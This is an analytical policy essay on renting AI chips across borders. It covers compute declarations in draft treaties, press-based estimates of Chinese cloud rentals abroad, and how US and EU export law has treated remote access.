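# Remote cloud access as a transfer of AI compute

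## What changes hands when AI compute is rented across a border?

Remote access to AI compute means using AI chips over a network without possessing them. It is usually a rental, in which a developer in one country pays to run its own software in a data center in another. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a customer who uses the computing power of chips in another company's data center, while the provider keeps the chips and the software and technology behind them.

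Governments have mostly tried to control AI compute through hardware. Export controls decide who may receive advanced chips, and the United States extended its controls to some rentals only in November 2026. Drafts of international agreements on AI would have each state declare the chips on its territory so that other states can check the count. A rental moves no chips, so customs officers have nothing to stop and inspectors find nothing missing. The people who draft such agreements have yet to settle whether states that declare their chips should also tell one another about new customers and their nationality.

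### Chips, clusters and training runs

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up the arithmetic of AI, mainly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, by splitting the work among many small processing cores. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators, defines a server, or node, as one computer, which may hold several accelerators. It defines a cluster as a group of linked servers that can work on one task, and a data center as the facility that gives clusters their power, cooling and connections. Accelerators are usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, bases its unit of capacity on that figure.

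Training consists of running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, after every batch. The most capable models require an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) explains that a 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reports on foreign customers who train large models in American clouds. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Chips in a big run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they sustain 40 per cent of peak speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 16,000 H100s would need about six months.

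Those sixteen thousand chips cannot work independently. At every step, each chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips pool their results before the next step can begin. That requires very fast links between servers. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore describes frontier training as taking place in clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, which current technology requires to be in the same place. This requirement may loosen, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects advances in distributed training to let data centers in different places act as one.

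The customer's engineers can be anywhere. The researcher Lennart Heim contrasted chips with missiles on this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*: "You can dial in remotely." The customer specifies how many machines it wants, of what type and with what network between them. The provider's scheduling software assigns the servers and gives the customer access. The customer's engineers then log in, copy their code and training data across the network and start the run. An ordinary processor in each server assigns tasks to the accelerators. Meanwhile, the provider's systems monitor temperature, power and network traffic, and record which customer is using which machines for billing. At intervals, the training code saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, which the customer can download.

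### The roles that renting splits apart

A company that trains AI on its own chips in its own building is the owner, operator and user of that compute. Renting splits these roles between parties that can be in different countries.

The chip maker designs and sells the accelerator and usually contracts out fabrication, most often to TSMC in Taiwan. The chip owner holds title to the hardware and may be only an investor. The operator runs the data center and rents out its capacity. Owner and operator are often the same company, but in the co-location business, a facility leases out space, power and cooling for servers that belong to somebody else. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes this business as growing fast in Southeast Asia. A reseller rents capacity from an operator and rents it on. The tenant decides what runs on the machines. The end user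 is whoever the work is finally for, which may be the tenant itself, its parent company or a client unknown to the operator.

Much of the policy literature uses a broader term, "compute provider". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, apply it to any entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure, and suggest extending it to technology companies that use their chips in-house. The broad term makes sense for a scheme of customer checks, but it is less suited to deciding which state should report what, because it covers parties that may answer to different governments.

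### What the customer controls at each layer

Providers sell access in layers, and the customer's control shrinks from one to the next.

When a customer rents whole physical servers, known as bare metal, it has them to itself and is responsible for all the software on them. The operator keeps the building and the network, but sees less of the customer's work than it otherwise would. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates data on how heavily the accelerators' cores and memory are used as difficult to collect on bare-metal services. With virtual machines, the operator runs its own software between the customer and the hardware. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system, code and data, even if it occupies only part of a server. The customer still chooses what runs inside it. Bare metal and virtual machines make up most of what the industry sells as infrastructure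 as a service (IaaS).

On a managed training platform, the provider also maintains the machines' software and schedules jobs. The customer supplies the data, chooses or writes the model, and starts the training. This gives the customer less control, but still enough to produce a new model. For this reason, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges the US Senate to cover such platforms as well as IaaS in a pending bill on remote access. With API access, the customer sends requests to a model that another company runs and receives the outputs. The customer controls the wording of its requests and perhaps a few settings, but not the weights, the training code or the choice of chips.

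A tenant training a frontier model will normally rent machines that it shares with nobody. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes such dedicated infrastructure for workloads of that size.

### What a declaration of compute lists

No agreement on declaring AI compute is in force, but the 2025 draft treaty is one of the most detailed drafts. It covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would submit a register of these clusters listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects (the links between chips). Each state would submit an updated register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, domestic or international, and wait for approval.

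Such a register lists chips by location because outsiders can check location. Inspectors can enter a declared building, read the chips' identifiers and compare them with the inventory, a method that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a state often has to find out where chips are before it can find out what they are doing. The registry in that report would also track the chips' owners, but they may not be the ones using the chips. The draft treaty's commentary suggests moving small groups of chips into larger monitored buildings while their owners continue to use them remotely, and treats this as a light burden because cloud customers already work that way. Gathering chips into declared sites may well therefore increase the amount of compute that is used from somewhere else.

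Customers get much less attention than chip locations in this literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals for agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include some reporting of how compute is used. Two would have compute providers check who their customers are. One, the draft treaty, would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement.

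### Sixteen thousand chips for 180 days

Suppose a company from state O owns and operates a data center in state H with 20,000 H100-class chips. Another company, whose ultimate parent (the firm at the top of its chain of ownership) is in state T, reserves 16,000 of the chips for 180 days. A deal of this size is realistic. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider.

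State H has to file its register the day before the tenancy starts and again 90 days later.

| | Day before the tenancy | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Site in state H | Site in state H |
| Type | H100-class | H100-class |
| Quantity | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Serial numbers | 20,000 numbers | The same 20,000 numbers |
| Interconnects | As built | As built |
| Outside the register: who decides what 16,000 of the chips run | The operator and its earlier customers | A company with its ultimate parent in state T |

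Both filings are complete and truthful. An inspector who checked every serial number on day 90 would find no discrepancy. The 14-day notice would not apply on its ordinary meaning, since the chips stay in their racks. State T's register would not change, because none of the chips are on its territory.

Better surveillance of buildings would not help, because the data center would look the same from above whichever customer was using it. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centers larger than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This one is about twice that size, so it is already easy to see.

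The draft treaty also obliges states to report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and it bans runs above 10^24. A 10^26 run would exceed that limit a hundredfold, so State H would have to stop it, whoever had ordered it. But the draft's designers concede that the political will for the full text does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. An agreement at that early stage might contain little more than declarations of chips, which would not reveal the tenancy. It could be drafted to cover tenancies too. Under the American rule of November 2026, a change in who gets the computing power of chips already installed abroad can require a new authorization, as the National Law Review explains in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

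### Rental and shipment compared

If the company in state O instead shipped the same 16,000 chips to state T and they ran for 180 days at 40 per cent of peak, they would perform just under 10^26 operations, as they would have in state H, and the same code and data would yield an equally capable model. Tan judges that rented compute is more than sufficient for training frontier models and for most commercial uses, and that a narrower set of applications, such as autonomous weapons, requires physical possession. Advocates of cloud controls argue from this equivalence that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip and allow the rental of its output.

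Heim and Egan, who opposed a blanket ban on rentals to China in 2023, stress that a cloud provider keeps oversight and control that a chip exporter loses. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter has no direct control over where it goes next and cannot see what it computes or stop it. A cloud provider can refuse customers from a given country if it checks who they are, can see how much compute each one uses, and can shut off access at any stage. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers already record the hardware a customer requests and the hours it uses, and rates both records as highly difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify. The customer also cannot remove the accelerators to resell them or install them in a military system.

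Rented access also ends when the contract does. On day 181 the tenant in state H has no chips, while a buyer in state T still has 16,000 and can start on the next model. This difference is large for a six-month tenancy but much smaller for the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan describes in Southeast Asia, which cover most of the time an accelerator is worth using for frontier work.

The power to cut off a tenant also weakens as the training run goes on, because the tenant can download the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in under half an hour. If the tenant has been downloading checkpoints and the operator closes the account on day 150, the tenant keeps a model with five sixths of its training done. Heim and Egan compare the two channels by control over country, user, use and later adjustment. These all concern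 access to the chips, so the comparison leaves out the trained model. Holding the weights in memory takes about 25 H100s, which state T may well have at home. If it does, the model can keep running there even if the operator, state H or state O switches off every chip in the data center.

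## How much AI work already runs on chips rented abroad?

Chinese developers probably rent the equivalent of about a million H100s outside China, roughly a third of the AI compute available to them. This estimate relies heavily on press reports because no cloud company or government has published a count. European and American developers also rent across borders, but their contracts attract less suspicion and the companies often announce them.

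### The large Chinese leases

The Financial Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips for five years. The chips are in several Southeast Asian data centers run by the American company Oracle. The newspaper's unnamed sources estimated the deal at $7 billion, with about 30 per cent due upfront. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded at once to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026).

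Nobody has disclosed which chips Tencent is renting, which countries they are in, or when the lease starts. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* calculates a price of about $1.60 per chip-hour (one chip reserved for one hour), compared with about $2.80 for an H100 on a one-year contract in August. The low price fits Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, better than the newer Blackwell generation. A Blackwell B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the lease could provide anywhere from 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents.

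The evidence for Tencent's earlier deal for 15,000 B200s is stronger. The provider, Datasection, is a Japanese data center operator, and the chips are in Japan and Australia. In a 2025 filing, Datasection gave a price of $3.09 per chip-hour for a three-year B200 contract with a customer it did not name. At that price, 15,000 chips for three years would cost $1.22 billion, almost exactly what the press reported for Tencent. The match shows that the reported price and chip count are plausible together, but it does not prove that Tencent is the customer.

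ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba are the biggest clients of Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that both are pursuing long leases similar to Tencent's, and that MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, rents significant capacity in China and abroad. It gives no chip counts for any of the three.

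Trade figures support the same conclusion, although import totals alone cannot measure rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese customers rent some of those chips remotely, while others have been sent on to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

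INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is among the smaller renters. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science. Tan cites this case to question whether individual renters have much capacity, arguing that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (train an existing one further) but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. "Orders of magnitude" seems too strong if the yardstick is 10^26 operations. In the table below, each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and chips are again assumed to sustain 40 per cent of peak speed.

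| Tenant and provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | Days to perform 10^26 operations | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 | About 510 | In use, according to the press |
| Moonshot, in Europe | 8,000 or more | 20,000 or more | At most about 146 | Talks only |
| Tencent and Datasection | 15,000 | 37,500 | About 78 | Agreed |
| Tencent and Oracle | About 100,000 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 12 to 29 | Agreed; start date undisclosed |

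INF Tech would need about 17 months for such a run, which is too slow for a company competing at the frontier. But INF Tech has about a third of the chips it would need to finish in six months. The times in the last two rows are optimistic because both of Tencent's leases are spread over several sites, so a single run could probably not use all the chips.

### Moonshot in Thailand, Europe and Indonesia

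Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has drawn more attention than any other Chinese company renting chips abroad. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused it on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation, and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of training its new model, Kimi K3, on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with the accusation.

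It is unclear whether Moonshot rented the servers. Kratsios spoke of acquired servers, whereas UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* describes the accusation as one of remote access through a Thai facility. The difference affects what a declaration of compute would reveal. A Thai register of server owners would show a Chinese company, or at least its subsidiary, if Moonshot owned the servers, but would show the company that rented them out if Moonshot was only a customer.

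CNBC revealed the European talks in November, citing four unnamed people. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), three of them said Moonshot was looking for Blackwell systems, and one of these three had heard of arrangements for clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two said the main interest was inference, meaning running finished models for users, while a third also knew of interest in clusters for training. None reported a signed contract.

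Other outlets tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the story. Tom's Hardware's article on Nvidia's crackdown says the European clusters are for inference, while the same outlet's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* still mentions the interest in training. All of this coverage relies on one set of interviews, so a dozen such articles are no better evidence than CNBC's original.

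Moonshot plausibly needs the chips for inference, because it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers around the launch of K3 to keep enough compute for existing ones. But 8,000 Blackwell chips could also be used for training, and could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. A tenant that rents whole machines can serve customers during the day and train at night, or switch from one to the other halfway through the contract. Statements about the deal's purpose from people close to the negotiations are therefore evidence of Moonshot's plans in 2026, but a weak guide to how the chips would later be used.

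Moonshot signed a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in Indonesia but abandoned it after the United States moved to restrict remote access, The Information reported on 19 November, citing two people with direct knowledge. The cluster was due to start operating as early as 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half of the price upfront, when 15 per cent is typical. The report gives no chip count, but at Datasection's B200 price, $150 million would pay for about 1,850 chips for three years.

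The deposit was high because operators and their lenders had expected for some time that Washington might ban such rentals, and they wanted more of the money before any ban. One of CNBC's sources said that a European proposal would have had Moonshot pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

Chinese companies also expected a ban. Shortly before the American rule appeared, Reuters reported in an article carried by Hindustan Times that they were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad. They feared that a scandal around Huang would renew support for a bill in Congress on remote access. The report relies on three unnamed people, who described tentative steps. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data center operators, and smaller labs were considering it. These accounts are not enough to estimate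 how many chips were involved.

Reports from unnamed insiders are reasonably good evidence that a negotiation took place, and somewhat weaker evidence of its price and size. People who know the terms of a contract may not know whether the machines have been installed or what runs on them. In the Indonesian case, for example, anyone adding up signed contracts in October would have counted a cluster that never ran a job for Moonshot. More contracts may go unfulfilled, since data centers that already serve Chinese customers above a certain size have 90 days to obtain an American licence.

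### How much of China's compute is abroad

The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which appeared in the first half of 2026. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Its central estimates are:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
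| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

Rentals make up 36 per cent of the total of about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million for rentals, so their share could be between a quarter and a half if the other three figures are right.

The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst, Aqib Zakaria, assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, and a computer then drew a value from every range, added them up and repeated this many times. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Zakaria used tender documents and other reports to set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. There can be no data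 on those, so much of the estimate depends on a guess about how much journalists have missed.

The next day, ChinaTalk published a second count by Nick Corvino, who estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need for its workloads. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, without having seen Zakaria's number. The match gives some support to the total but is little evidence for the number of rented chips. Zakaria's total would still have matched if he had counted half a million too many rented chips and half a million too few smuggled ones.

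King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives bounds instead of a best guess. She bases the lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, on rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves about 16 million, and removing what American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent, and Chinese companies would reach this upper bound only if they rented all of it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

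Epoch AI's figures offer another check on the rental share, because its totals for China exclude rented compute, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains. Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, including undetected chips, is 660,000, which brings the total inside China to just under 1.9 million. Adding ChinaTalk's million rented chips again gives a rental share of about 36 per cent, while adding King's 670,000 gives about 26 per cent. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch.

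All of these estimates probably miss some rentals inside the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies also use American data centers but prefer those in other countries, where the US government has less power to collect intelligence on them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented that the distance between China and the data center should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about latency, because only the links between the chips need to be fast. Press reports also contradict ChinaTalk. According to the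 Financial Times, Chinese companies use Southeast Asian capacity especially for training, and Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models there.

A better reason for caution is that a million H100-equivalents spread across many providers and sites cannot be combined to train one model, though a frontier training run needs only a small fraction of them. No public source shows how the million are split between training and inference.

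### Why Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies want far more chips than they can get at home. The same Tom's Hardware article on Nvidia's crackdown puts China's supply of its own AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas. Huawei is expected to supply 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu together about a million, and the chip designer Cambricon 300,000. Demand is well above 5 million and could more than double in 2027.

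Counting chips understates the shortage, because most Chinese chips are much slower than an H100. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about three quarters of an H100 and the older 910B as about a third. Alibaba's chips average about 0.15 of an H100, so the 470,000 sold so far equal only 70,500 H100s. These ratios assume the chips reach their advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

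The market research firm TrendForce forecasts in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) that domestic products will take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That figure counts chips sold in China, so it excludes chips rented abroad. An Nvidia chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia, for example, is a sale to Malaysia. China could therefore reach 100 per cent domestic chips by this measure while its developers trained their best models on American ones.

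The US and Chinese governments both make it difficult to import better chips into China. The United States bans sales of the B300 to China. It licenses the older H200 case by case, but Beijing has been withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s are reportedly stuck in storage in Hong Kong. These restrictions let smugglers charge high prices. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A company that rents the same chips abroad avoids that markup, even if it has to pay a large deposit.

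### Renting across borders outside China

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so developers in almost every other country depend to some extent on foreign owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Because ownership is weak evidence of use, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately estimates how much compute each developer uses, and notes that some mainly rent. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its capacity from Google.

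Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known AI developer, trained its early language models on GPUs rented from the American company CoreWeave, according to LeMagIT's *Infrastructure IA : l'onde de choc CoreWeave*. Mistral was also an early customer of the Dutch company Nebius, as were Germany's Black Forest Labs and the American coding platform Cursor. Nebius has data centers in Britain, Iceland, Finland and France, but most of its capacity is in the United States, according to Techzine's *Nebius expands AI through billion-dollar deals with Microsoft and Meta*. A French developer that signs with a Dutch provider may therefore be training in Finland or the United States, and the provider's nationality isn't enough to tell which.

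American companies also rent abroad, and on a larger scale than most of the Chinese deals. In 2025 Microsoft contracted with the British start-up Nscale for roughly 200,000 GB300 chips. Ronil (2025), in *AI startup Nscale scores a massive GPU deal with Microsoft*, gives the planned sites: 104,000 chips in Texas, 52,000 in Norway, 23,000 in England and 12,600 in Portugal. The 87,600 chips planned for Europe are nearly as many as Tencent leases from Oracle. Microsoft also runs one of the world's largest clouds and can rent this capacity to its own customers, so the Norwegian government could know that Microsoft is the tenant in Narvik without knowing who is training AI models there.

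Developers could clear up much of this uncertainty, but few do. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* recommends that developers list both training and inference hardware in the documentation they publish with a model. They would also have to name the hardware's operator and the country where it is located to reveal a cross-border rental.

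## Does export law treat remote access as a transfer?

Until November 2026, American export law mostly did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, concluded in 2009 that a cloud provider ships nothing to its customers. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data center could therefore let customers use chips remotely from countries where shipping those chips would have required a licence.

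Export law nevertheless covers many events in which no goods cross a border. For example, a conversation or a change in who controls a satellite can be an export. States that want to notify one another of changes in tenancy could copy parts of these rules, even if a tenancy is not an export under any of them.

### Exports that never pass through customs

A foreign factory can often do as much with a machine's drawings as with the machine itself. Export controls therefore also cover software and technology that are specially designed or necessary for developing, producing or using controlled items, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2018). "Technology" here means technical data, such as blueprints, and practical know-how. Lawyers call it an intangible transfer when someone sends technology electronically or passes it on by word of mouth.

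A European Union regulation of 2000 counted sending software or technology abroad by electronic media, fax or telephone as an export. *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means*, an EU paper on applying the regulation available from EU Monitor, points out that these transfers pass no border control and need no carrier. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export, reexport or transfer two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any destination or any foreign person. It lifted the requirement for selected American entities at the end of the month, as the law firm Cassels (2026) reports.

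In a classic intangible transfer, the recipient gets something it lacked, such as a drawing, a program or an explanation, whereas a cloud tenant gets only the use of a machine.

### Four American definitions applied to one tenancy

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, apply to American items anywhere in the world and to some foreign items made with American technology. The table applies definitions from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* to the earlier example, in which a company whose ultimate parent is in state T rents 16,000 chips in state H. The chips are assumed to be subject to the EAR.

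| Term | What it covers | Does the tenancy qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States | No, the chips are already abroad |
| Reexport | Shipping or transmitting an item from one foreign country to another | No, the chips stay in state H |
| Transfer (in-country) | A new end use or end user for an item that stays in one foreign country | Debatable: is the tenant the chips' new end user? |
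| Deemed export or reexport | Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner without sending it to that person's country | No, unless the operator also reveals controlled technology or source code |

A deemed export takes place inside the United States. Suppose an American chip company employs an engineer in California who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, and a colleague explains a controlled production process to her. The law treats this as an export to India. If sending the technology there requires a licence, the company needs one before the conversation. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a demonstration, a briefing or a document can count as an export even if nothing leaves the laboratory.

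American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. For everyone else, the EAR consider only their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The separate American arms export rules count every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who was born Indian and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Indian and Canadian under the arms rules.

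Suppose the same engineer logs in to a cluster and runs her own program on the company's newest chips. Under the EAR, a release occurs only if she inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or if someone passes either to her in speech or writing. Using a chip normally reveals neither, however powerful the chip is.

The rule on spacecraft is closer to a tenancy because it concerns control of hardware. Someone in the United States exports most kinds of spacecraft by transferring registration, control or ownership to a national of a country under an American arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran), even if the satellite stays in the same orbit. A tenant has less control over a chip than the new controller has over a satellite, since the data center's operator can still switch the chip off. But the rule shows that regulators can define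 a change of control as an export.

### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

BIS (2009) kept rentals outside the EAR in a letter of 13 January 2009 that answered a company's questions about grid and cloud computing. It wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

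Under the letter, a provider still makes an export if it sends the customer controlled software to connect with, and controlled manuals or technical advice on using the service are also subject to the EAR. If the customer exports the results of its calculations, the provider is normally not the exporter. BIS added that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

In a second letter, in January 2011, BIS concluded that cloud providers needed no deemed-export licence for their foreign IT administrators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) read the first letter as making the customer the only possible exporter, and found that hard to reconcile with ordinary export principles. That reading overstates the letter, in which BIS wrote that a user outside the United States could not be the exporter either.

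The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerns software that customers use online without downloading. BIS reasoned that a foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back, so "there is no export of software". Certain foreign governments could therefore use restricted encryption programs on that server without a licence. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view literalist. It argued that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on a remote server uses it just as if it were on a local hard drive, apart from a slight lag.

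BIS's reading fits the wording of the EAR well. The regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and processing time is none of these. The opposite reading could also have required providers to consider export licences for ordinary web hosting and online storage.

The reasoning is weaker as a guide to renting AI clusters, because it depends only on what the provider sends to the user. An in-country transfer requires a new end use or end user, but nothing has to be sent. The EAR's present definition of such a transfer dates from 2016, after all three letters. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied this concept to chips that cloud providers already held. BIS warned that a licence might be needed if the parties knew that the new user would train models for a company based in a D:5 country and that the models would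 serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The facts have also changed since 2008, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to BIS that year described customers who stored data or ran predetermined programs on pools of machines. The provider could not see which application a customer was running, and nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. A developer that rents 16,000 chips for six months, by contrast, runs its own training code on machines that the operator has reserved for it by name.

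The fourth answer in the 2009 letter concerned License Exception APP, a standing exemption that allowed exporters at the time to send many computers abroad. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing the machines physically or "computationally". BIS held that this condition still applied when a provider used such a computer to offer a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. The condition did not apply to clouds in which it was impossible to distinguish access to individual systems.

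In 2009, American law already limited remote access according to the user's nationality, and the limit still applied when the hardware went abroad. The excuse for not applying it to clouds would not work for dedicated AI servers, because operators know which tenant has which machines. The limit was gone by 2012, when the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) marked the paragraph that had contained it as reserved.

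Regulators have continued to attach other conditions to hardware. Applications to export high-performance computers to certain countries must include a security safeguard plan, according to the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile. A January 2026 US rule on selling chips to China requires the recipient to have procedures that prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The November 2026 rule also attaches its conditions to the chips, and WilmerHale calls it a significant exception to the 2009 guidance.

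### Encrypted data held in a foreign cloud

A cloud customer that stores controlled designs on a foreign server might be exporting them. The EAR now exempt sending or storing unclassified technology and software if the customer encrypts the data end to end with methods that meet American government standards. No third party may receive the means of decrypting the data, and the customer may not deliberately store it in a D:5 country, although data that passes through one on the internet does not count as stored there. The American arms rules contain a matching exemption, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

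Under this exemption, a foreign provider can hold a controlled file without receiving an export, because it cannot read the file. Under the EAR, knowingly handing over a password that would release the contents without authorization requires the same kind of authorization as sharing the contents themselves. The rules therefore depend much more on whether a foreigner can read the file than on where it is stored.

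The exemption weakens the argument that export law can deal only with movement, although it protects customers' data and does not settle the status of providers' chips. If sending a file abroad is not an export when nobody there can read it, a regulator could also treat a chip as transferred when somebody gains the ability to use it, even if the chip never moves.

### Wassenaar, European and Canadian rules

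The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, adopted *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* in 2006. The document defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, whether as technical data or as technical assistance such as training and consulting. Computing time does not fit this definition, although instructions for operating a controlled machine might. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, endorsed its own practices for intangible transfers in July 2025, according to its *Good Practices*, and these also concern technology.

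EU Regulation 2021/821 makes the Wassenaar standards directly applicable law in every member state and also covers technical assistance (SIPRI 2026). Under Article 2, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU is an export. Letting someone on another continent open a controlled file on a server in Paris can therefore count as an export. Renting out the server's processors does not make software or technology available unless the provider supplies controlled software with them.

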